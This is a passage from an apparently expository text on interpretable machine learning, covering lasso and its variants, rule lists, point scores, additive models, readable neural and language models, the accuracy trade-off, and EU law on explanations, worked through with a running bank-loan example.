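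The calculation is simplest when the features are uncorrelated and the squares in each column of $X$ add up to 1, which mathematicians call the orthonormal case. The problem then splits into a separate one for each feature. If $b_j$ is the least-squares coefficient, the lasso minimises $\tfrac12(b_j-\beta_j)^2+\lambda|\beta_j|$, and the solution is

$$\hat\beta_j=\operatorname{sign}(b_j)\,\max(|b_j|-\lambda,\,0).$$

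This rule is called soft-thresholding. It moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$ and stops at zero.

In lasso, a tiny step from $\beta_j=0$ towards $b_j$ reduces the error term at a rate of $|b_j|$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. If $|b_j|$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the step increases the total, so the best coefficient is exactly zero. Ridge regression has the penalty $\tfrac12\lambda\beta_j^2$, which rises at a rate of $\lambda\beta_j$. This rate is zero at $\beta_j=0$, so a small enough step towards any nonzero $b_j$ lowers the total. The ridge solution is $b_j/(1+\lambda)$, which is closer to zero than $b_j$ but is zero only when $b_j$ is.

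Suppose the bank trains a new model on its three features, and least squares gives the coefficients 4, −1.5 and 0.6. With $\lambda=1$ the penalties change them as follows:

| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 4 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| Lasso | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ridge | 2 | −0.75 | 0.3 |

Keeping the coefficient for years in the job at 0.6 would add a penalty of 0.6. Halving it to 0.3 would add 0.045 in error and 0.3 in penalty, or 0.345 in total. Setting it to zero would bring the total to only 0.18, all of it error.

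When features are correlated there is no such simple formula, but the solution can be drawn for two features. The pairs of coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most some limit form a diamond with its corners on the axes. The lasso solution is the point where an ellipse of equal squared error, growing outwards from the least-squares solution, first touches the diamond. It often touches at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The corresponding region for ridge regression is a disc, which has no corners, so ridge regression rarely makes a coefficient exactly zero.

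The loan model is easiest to read with each feature measured in standard deviations. Soft-thresholding works the same way on that scale if the objective uses the average squared error instead of the sum. An applicant's score starts at the average, rises by 3 points for each standard deviation of income above the mean, and falls by half a point for each standard deviation of debt above the mean. Years in the job have no effect. Someone one standard deviation above the mean in income and two above it in debt scores 3 − 1 = 2 points more than average.

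Dropping features also determines how the model treats newcomers without a guarantor, the group missing from the records. They get the same score as people with the same income and debt who have spent twenty years in the job. The loan officer can see this immediately from the formula, but the formula is not evidence that this treatment is sensible.

### Choosing the penalty

Analysts usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. Tibshirani used the fivefold version, in which analysts divide the records at random into five parts. For each value of $\lambda$, they train a model on four parts and measure its prediction error on the fifth, repeating this until each part has served once as the test. They then average the five errors and choose the $\lambda$ with the lowest average. Tibshirani tried 15 settings of the penalty, which meant training 75 models.

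It is also worth looking at the models that lost. A regularisation path shows every coefficient as the penalty changes. For the loan model it contains these points:

| λ | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Years in the job drops out of the model at $\lambda=0.6$, debt at $\lambda=1.5$ and income at $\lambda=4$. A loan officer who sees only the row for $\lambda=1$ might think that years in the job is worthless and debt is essential, even though a moderately larger penalty would remove debt too. When features are correlated, a coefficient may grow for a while as the penalty increases.

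In an example with real data, Tibshirani used eight clinical measures to predict the level of prostate-specific antigen in men about to have surgery for prostate cancer. The chosen model kept three: cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Tibshirani then repeated the fit on 200 resampled versions of the data. The middle 90% of the coefficients for prostate weight included zero, so its selection was quite uncertain.

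Cross-validation picks the penalty that gives the best predictions, and a few useless features do little harm to predictions, so the lasso can keep them. In one of Tibshirani's simulations, only three of eight features affected the outcome. The lasso, with a penalty chosen by a close relative of cross-validation, kept all three in 95.5% of runs, but it nearly always kept useless features too and selected exactly the right three in only 2.5%. Best-subset selection found the exact model more often (24%) but kept all three in only 53.5% of runs.

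### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a model transparent. Simulatability means a person can consider the whole model at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability means each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it will reach a unique solution.

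The loan model does well on all three. The loan officer can calculate a score in their head, and income and debt are familiar quantities. The lasso's objective is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

But a sparse model can still be very large. In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data*, Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2025) used the lasso to predict people's height from 1,080,968 genetic variants in the UK Biobank, a large research database. The lasso dropped about 95% of the variants and kept 55,038. Calculating one prediction by hand, at one multiplication a second, could take 15 hours.

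Lipton doubts that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks, partly because of models like this. Lipton accepts that linear models have more algorithmic transparency, since nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. But a linear model loses simulatability when it has very many features, and decomposability when its features are heavily engineered. Linear models often need such features to match the accuracy of a deep network, which can work with almost raw data.

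Lipton is right about size, since the height model has about 20 times as many parameters as the small network described earlier, which has 2,801. But each coefficient in the height model has the same effect on everyone's prediction, unlike a network's weights.

When a few plain features predict well, as in the loan example, the linear model is also easier to read in all three of Lipton's senses.

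### Two features with the same information

Suppose the bank records income twice, once from the application form and once from the tax return. If the two columns were identical, coefficients of 3 and 0 would give the same predictions as 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5. The lasso penalty would also be the same, because the absolute values add up to 3 each time. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that the lasso has no unique solution in this situation, so even its algorithmic transparency is incomplete.

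Real columns differ slightly, and those differences determine which one the lasso keeps. Suppose the two incomes have a correlation of 0.99, and their coefficients are 4.00 for the form and 3.96 for the tax return when each is the only feature. With $\lambda=1$, the lasso gives the form 3 and the tax return 0. If a slightly different set of borrowers swapped the two original coefficients, the lasso would give the form 0 and the tax return 3. The predictions would hardly change, but a reader would draw the opposite conclusion about which document matters. The same can happen in LIME, which can use the lasso to choose the features in its explanations.

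Zou and Hastie's remedy, the elastic net, adds a squared penalty to the absolute one:

$$\tfrac12\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\lVert\beta\rVert_1+\tfrac12\lambda_2\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2.$$

The extra penalty favours sharing because the squares of 1.5 and 1.5 add up to 4.5, while those of 3 and 0 add up to 9. With both penalties set to 1, the two incomes get coefficients of 1.02 and 0.98, and reversing the figures swaps the coefficients. Because this version shrinks the coefficients twice, Zou and Hastie multiply them by $1+\lambda_2$, which gives 2.03 and 1.95. The elastic net can also select more features than there are records, which the lasso cannot.

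The drawback is a longer formula whose coefficients are hard to interpret separately. Each coefficient describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, but hardly any applicant has a higher income on the form and the same income on the tax return. It is better to read the two income coefficients together, as about 4 points per standard deviation of income.

Another approach is to measure the instability. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) fit the lasso to many random halves of the records and keep the features that it selects in a large share of the fits. They tried this on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with activity measurements for 4,088 genes. To create features known to be useless, they shuffled the measurements of all but six genes across the samples. The lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled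 genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones, and all six did when they added more randomness to the selection.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also bound the expected number $V$ of useless features that get through:

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of features, $q$ is the average number selected from a half-sample over all the penalties tried, and $\pi$ is the share of fits in which a feature must appear to be kept. With 4,088 features, 20 selected on average and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 0.12. The bound holds only if the useless features are statistically interchangeable, which is seldom true of real features, and if the lasso does no worse than random guessing.

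If each of the two income columns appears in about half the fits, both may miss the stability selection threshold even though every fit uses one of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one member of a related group appears, which would solve this problem if the analyst knows the groups.

### Zeros and shrunken coefficients

A zero coefficient in a lasso model means that the feature did not improve the fit enough to justify its penalty, given the other features. The feature may still be relevant. Tibshirani ran a simulation in which all eight features had the same true coefficient, 0.85, and the cross-validated lasso still set three of them to zero on average. Ridge regression, which keeps every feature, predicted considerably better in that simulation.

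This matters when the bank checks for discrimination. If its records contained both age and years since the first job, the lasso might keep only the second and set age's coefficient to zero. The model would still score older and younger applicants differently, but an auditor who looked only for a non-zero coefficient on age would miss the difference.

The coefficients that survive are biased towards zero. In the loan model, the penalty shrank income's least-squares coefficient by a quarter and debt's by two thirds, so income's went from 2.7 times the size of debt's to six times. An easy correction is to fit ordinary least squares to the selected features, which restores the coefficients to 4 and −1.5 here.

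A p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least as far from zero as the estimated one if the true coefficient were zero. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2013) explains that the usual p-values are too small for features the lasso has selected, because those features were chosen for looking strong in the same data. One solution is to select features on half the records and test them on the other half. Lee and colleagues instead use all the records and correct for the selection. They work out which outcomes would have led the lasso to choose the same features with the same signs, and compare the result only with those.

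Suppose that in the loan model, debt's coefficient of −1.5 has a standard error of 0.5, so it is three standard errors from zero. The ordinary p-value is 0.003. But debt could enter the model only if its least-squares coefficient was above 1 or below −1, at least two standard errors from zero. A feature with no effect would meet that condition 4.6% of the time and be more than three standard errors from zero 0.27% of the time. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.27/4.6, or about 0.06, which most researchers would not call significant. The method assumes normally distributed errors and a penalty fixed in advance.

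### Signs that change

A feature's coefficient in a lasso model sometimes has the opposite sign from its coefficient in a regression on that feature alone. Richland and colleagues counted 6,698 such reversals in the height model, 12% of its coefficients. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression* (Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2025) introduces uniLasso, a variant that prevents them. It first fits a separate regression for each feature and predicts each record's outcome from a fit that leaves that record out. A lasso then combines these predictions using non-negative weights. Each feature's final coefficient is its one-feature coefficient multiplied by its weight, so it either keeps its sign or becomes zero.

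In the orthonormal case, and ignoring the step of leaving records out, uniLasso shrinks a coefficient by $\lambda/|b_j|$ instead of $\lambda$. The loan coefficients become 3.75, −0.83 and 0. Large coefficients are therefore less biased than under the lasso, while years in the job still drops out.

Chatterjee and colleagues also tested the method's stability on the prices of 205 cars, fitting models to 50 random selections of the data. For a typical pair of uniLasso models, more than 80% of the features used by either model appeared in both, compared with 60% for the lasso. To predict height, uniLasso used 34,256 variants, 38% fewer than the lasso, and was almost as accurate. With age and sex included, uniLasso explained 70.7% of the variation and the lasso 71.3%. But only 27% of the variants used by either uniLasso or the lasso appeared in both models, which is strong evidence against taking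 a zero coefficient to mean that a feature is irrelevant. A model with 34,256 coefficients is also far too large for anyone to simulate.

A reversed sign isn't always a fault, either. Suppose income and debt have a correlation of 0.6, because people who earn more can borrow more, and their joint coefficients are 4 and −1.5. With debt as the only feature, its coefficient would be −1.5 + 0.6 × 4 = 0.9, so larger debts would appear to go with better repayment. UniLasso could not then give debt a negative coefficient, and the bank would not see that, among people with the same income, larger debts go with worse repayment. Chatterjee and colleagues constructed a similar case, in which uniLasso's error was about twice the lasso's. They point out that cross-validation would reveal the poor fit, and they suggest running an ordinary lasso on uniLasso's errors to correct it.

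None of these methods turns a coefficient into a causal effect. Lipton notes that an unrecorded factor may cause both a feature and the outcome, and that people can change a feature without changing what it stands for. In credit scoring, for instance, borrowers can raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. A coefficient can suggest that reducing debt would help people repay, but testing that requires an experiment or causal assumptions that don't come from the loan records.

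## Other models built to be read, and what they cost in accuracy

A linear model gives each feature a single coefficient, so a one-unit change in the feature has the same effect anywhere in its range. Many features don't work like that. An extra year of age adds little to a 30-year-old's risk of dying from pneumonia but considerably more to a 75-year-old's. Several other kinds of model can fit such patterns and still be readable.

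### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The bank's tree might start with whether the applicant has a guarantor, go on to whether debt exceeds half of income, and end in "leaves" that each contain a prediction, such as "will repay". A rule list is a simpler model, an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits the case gives the prediction.

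The standard algorithms, CART and C4.5, build trees greedily. They pick the question that best separates the outcomes, divide the records by the answer, and repeat within each part. A greedy algorithm can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose borrowers with irregular pay default only on loans with fixed instalments, borrowers with steady pay default only on loans with flexible instalments, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither fact predicts default by itself, so a greedy algorithm would not favour either as the first question, although a tree with four leaves that used both would make no mistakes.

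The alternative is to search for the best small tree directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines "best" as the model $f$ with the lowest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies record }i]+\lambda\times\text{size}(f),$$

where the size is the number of leaves or rules, and $\lambda$ is the accuracy that the analyst would give up to remove one of them. With $\lambda=0.01$, a tree with 5 leaves that misclassifies 8% of the records has a total of 0.13. It beats a tree with 9 leaves that misclassifies 6%, whose total is 0.15.

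There are far too many possible trees to try them all, but the search can rule out most of them without evaluating them. Once it has found the tree with a total of 0.13, it can ignore every tree with 13 or more leaves, because their size alone adds at least 0.13 to their totals. Tighter bounds of the same kind rule out more groups of trees. When no candidates are left, the best tree found so far is proven to have the lowest possible total. The proof covers only the training records, so the bank would still have to test the tree on other loans.

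CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, took under a minute to find the best rule list for a set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the same data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool that needs more than 130 inputs.

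The more inputs a model needs, the more likely it is that one of them is wrong. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of the COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error ($1-0.99^{130}$), compared with 3% for a form that asks only for age, sex and prior offences. Anyone reading the short list can also see that it treats young men differently from young women, so a defendant could challenge it on that ground.

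### Point scores

A point score is a linear model with few features and whole-number coefficients, so people can work it out on paper. Doctors have developed hundreds of them. The criminologist Ernest Burgess designed one for parole decisions in 1928, and it gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant.

One of Rudin's example models estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives one or two points for repeated past arrests, one for a past arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older.

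| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two past arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has an estimated risk of 73.1%.

An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose these points. It searches the whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the coefficients that minimise the prediction error plus a fixed penalty for each feature used. Unlike the lasso's penalty, this one doesn't grow with the coefficient, so it doesn't shrink the coefficients of the features that stay in. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary model is easier, but it tends to produce inaccurate scores. If three features have coefficients of 0.4, rounding turns all three into 0, and anyone with all three features loses 1.2 points. The exact search is hard, but RiskSLIM can finish it in a few minutes for a moderate number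 of features. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a medical score by hand.

### Additive models

Point scores divide age into a few bands, which is crude when risk changes gradually. A generalised additive model gives each feature a curve:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the function $g$ is usually the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so an increase of 1 in a curve's value multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If every curve is a straight line, the model is logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes.

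Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted additive models to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). An average risk of around 10% is a score of −2.2. The age curve adds 0.35 for an 86-year-old, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient is average in every other way, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk of death.

The curves came from boosting, a method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Ordinary boosted models, such as those built with the program XGBoost, let each tree use several features, which makes the model a black box. If each tree may use only one feature, all the trees that use age add up to a single curve for age. Explainable boosting machines are the modern version of this approach, and *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) calls them the state of the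 art among additive models. Neural additive models use a neural network to learn each curve instead. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that estimates all the curves for a new dataset in one pass.

Separate curves cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age among patients without cancer but falls with age among those who have it. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for pairs of features, $f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$, which people can read as heat maps. Their method fits the single curves first, then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain. Using cross-validation, they kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms including the single curves.

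They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which of about 300,000 hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
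| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models matched or beat the black boxes on both tasks. But the readmission model had 4,456 terms, too many to read as a whole. Caruana and colleagues instead took three patients and showed the six terms that contributed most to each one's risk.

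### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large project used the pneumonia records and similar data to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project didn't use the neural networks because of what a less accurate model had learned.

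That model had learned the rule mentioned earlier, that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team asked the doctors about it. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight into intensive care. The care they got there worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

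The rule was right for predicting who would die under the usual care, but using it to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because sending asthmatics home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. Caruana (2022) argues in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since the asthmatics among them had received the same care.

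The neural networks had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The team could have retrained them without the asthma feature, but had no way of knowing what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they received unusually aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

Two decades later, the additive model learned the same pattern, which was easy to spot in its asthma graph. Caruana and colleagues could repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it, without changing the other 55 terms. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates such an edit, which gives asthmatics an average risk. This is a cautious correction, because their true risk without special care is probably higher.

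Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable, because the model could still learn part of the pattern from other features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a missing feature, whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist, and retraining. The model would then probably learn that asthma by itself raises the risk. The bank could likewise add a column for guarantors, but this would not supply the missing records of newcomers who had no guarantor.

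In the other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The 1990s project had missed both. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, which stood for "normal" or "not measured", and nobody had a value between 40 and 120. A histogram would have shown the zeros and the gap before training.

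The risk jumps at around age 67, perhaps because people's activity and insurance change when they retire. It jumps again at 86, but Caruana and colleagues couldn't tell whether this second jump was real. They warn against reading any of the curves as causal.

### Neural networks with a readable layer

Additive models need features that mean something on their own. The brightness of one pixel has no such meaning, so fitting a curve to it wouldn't help distinguish a sparrow from a finch. For images, researchers have instead tried to make one stage of a neural network readable.

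In a concept bottleneck model, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named in 2020, a network first predicts concepts that people have chosen and labelled, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. A second model, often a linear one, then predicts the bird's species from those concepts alone. Users can read the concepts and correct them. If the network labels a grey wing as brown, an expert can change that value and get a new prediction.

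In this design, information can leak past the concepts. Suppose two species both have brown wings, and training rewards the network for predicting both the species and the concepts correctly. The network may learn to give "brown wing" a probability of 0.97 for one species and 0.91 for the other. A reader would take both values as "yes", but the second model can use the difference to tell the species apart. The stated reason, a brown wing, then has little to do with the answer. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 removes this difference, but accuracy suffers if the concepts don't contain enough information for the task.

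Rudin describes another image network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. It might identify a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. The network actually bases its prediction on the weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. People can easily follow the weighted sum, but they cannot read the ordinary network layers that compute the similarities.

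### Language models built to be read

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, has a concept layer of this kind, described in Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). An automated system first labelled a training text of more than a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) with over 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient descent" and "Mediterranean cuisine". Before the model predicts a token, it rewrites its internal state as a sum of three parts: the labelled concepts, further concepts discovered in training, and a remainder. The final step is linear, so each possible next token's score is exactly the sum of these parts' contributions. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, more than 84% of the contribution comes from the concept module.

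In a LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic objected that the model could look interpretable even if the named concepts didn't cause its decisions. Each concept's contribution does enter the score, and users can change the output by strengthening or suppressing it, which answers part of the objection. But the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the activity labelled "Mediterranean cuisine" carries only that meaning, so leakage remains possible. The layers that determine which concepts are active are also as opaque as those in any other model, and Guide Labs does not call the model fully transparent.

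To measure the cost, Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept layer at many sizes. The layer made predictions slightly worse by a roughly constant amount, which did not grow with scale. The company also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
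| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

The result is respectable for the computing power used, but the other models date from 2023 to 2025 and were small even then. The constant loss of accuracy is more encouraging, if it holds for much larger models. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an instruction-following version, available by invitation from June 2026.

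Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the weights themselves readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, their method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix. It gradually keeps fewer until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

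They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could still perform a simple task with everything else frozen at its average value. Across 20 tasks, these parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller in their models than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects quotation marks of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the model, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

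Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so the same number of brackets produces a weaker signal in a longer text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did, which is much better evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible diagram would be. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

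The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models. Explaining each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the team had picked them because they looked simple. In preliminary work, the team also linked a sparse model to an ordinary one by translating between them at each layer. Changing the quotation-mark unit in the sparse model then changed which mark the ordinary model was more likely to produce.

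A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

Caruana and colleagues start from the view that people often have to choose between accuracy and intelligibility. Rudin disagrees, arguing that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data are structured and the features meaningful, and that high-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

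Part of the evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, with records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data and in its own assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In a 2018 competition on credit scoring, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on that data.

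Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$\{f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models under consideration, $L$ is the error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Limited data make this set larger. If the bank's best model is right on 90% of 2,000 test loans, that figure has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a model that scores 89.5% may be just as good. Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly, as the lasso and uniLasso models of height did.

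Rudin claims that a large and varied Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about typical datasets. If every simple model is much less accurate than the best complex one, the set contains no simple models. Even when it does contain one, finding it may be hard. The set also raises a fairness problem that a readable model doesn't remove. An applicant may learn exactly why the bank's model refused the loan, even though an equally accurate model would have approved it.

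Benchmarks on tabular data partly support Rudin. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network for such data that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features readable, and compares it with standard models on seven datasets. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. The averages and gaps below are calculated from the paper's published results.

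| Model | Average score | Smallest gap to XGBoost | Largest gap to XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.827 | – | – |
| XNNTab | 0.809 | 0.002 ahead | 0.064 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.806 | 0.001 ahead | 0.072 |
| Random forest | 0.785 | 0.003 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.758 | 0.015 | 0.190 |
| Logistic regression | 0.580 | 0.015 | 0.616 |

Logistic regression is nearly as good as XGBoost on some datasets and useless on others. The comparison does not include an additive model, which would have been the most interesting competitor. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) finds explainable boosting machines competitive with XGBoost and random forests on several widely used datasets. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models do well on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome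 depends on combinations of many features.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were the most accurate at predicting quantities. For classification, the ranking was much harder to predict. Methods that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts the longer training and argues that avoiding a flawed model in a high-stakes decision is worth an analyst's time.

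The accuracy cost of a readable model depends on what counts as readable. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) treats transparency as a spectrum that depends on the audience as well as the model. An additive model with 4,456 terms is nearly transparent to a statistician checking a single curve, but nearly opaque to a patient.

For tabular data, the bank should expect to lose little accuracy with a good additive model, and should measure the loss before accepting a black box. For language, no readable model comes close to the best models. The sparse transformers need at least 100 times the computing power for the same ability, and Steerling-8B makes only the last step of its computation readable. A Rashomon set might contain a readable model that comes close, but that is of little use until somebody can find it.

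### Do people decide better with a readable model?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw predictions from a model with either two or eight features, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth had no model. The versions gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

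People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people using it. Those people were still more accurate than the group without a model.

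The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average.

The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, but a warning about the unusual layout removed it. The coefficients probably distracted people from the apartment itself. A loan officer checking the formula might likewise overlook something odd in an application, so the bank could ask for the officer's own judgement first.

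These were large, preregistered experiments, but the participants were laypeople who each made about a dozen quick estimates with one kind of model. The doctors who explained the asthma rule were experts reviewing a model before anyone used it. Transparency helped the experimenters in the same way, because they could tell from the coefficient for bathrooms which apartments would make the model fail.

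### What the law should require

Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce because regulators wouldn't have to decide which models are interpretable enough. It would also produce the evidence needed to apply the stronger rule.

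Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, also want rules to distinguish the two kinds of explanation. They call post-hoc explanations "guestimates" and ask policymakers to define "no-go" zones for them, depending on the type of decision and its impact. In fields like law enforcement, finance and health care, they would allow such explanations only as a last resort, if at all.

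The paper's three authors work for PolyML, the company whose method it promotes. The method selects a few important features, typically three to seven, before training, and they argue that any model built on those features is fully interpretable. This is wrong, because the small neural network described earlier has only three features and nobody could follow its 2,801 parameters. Knowing which features a model uses is useful, but it doesn't show how the model combines them.

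European law does not make this distinction. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that right in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

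The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, but telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

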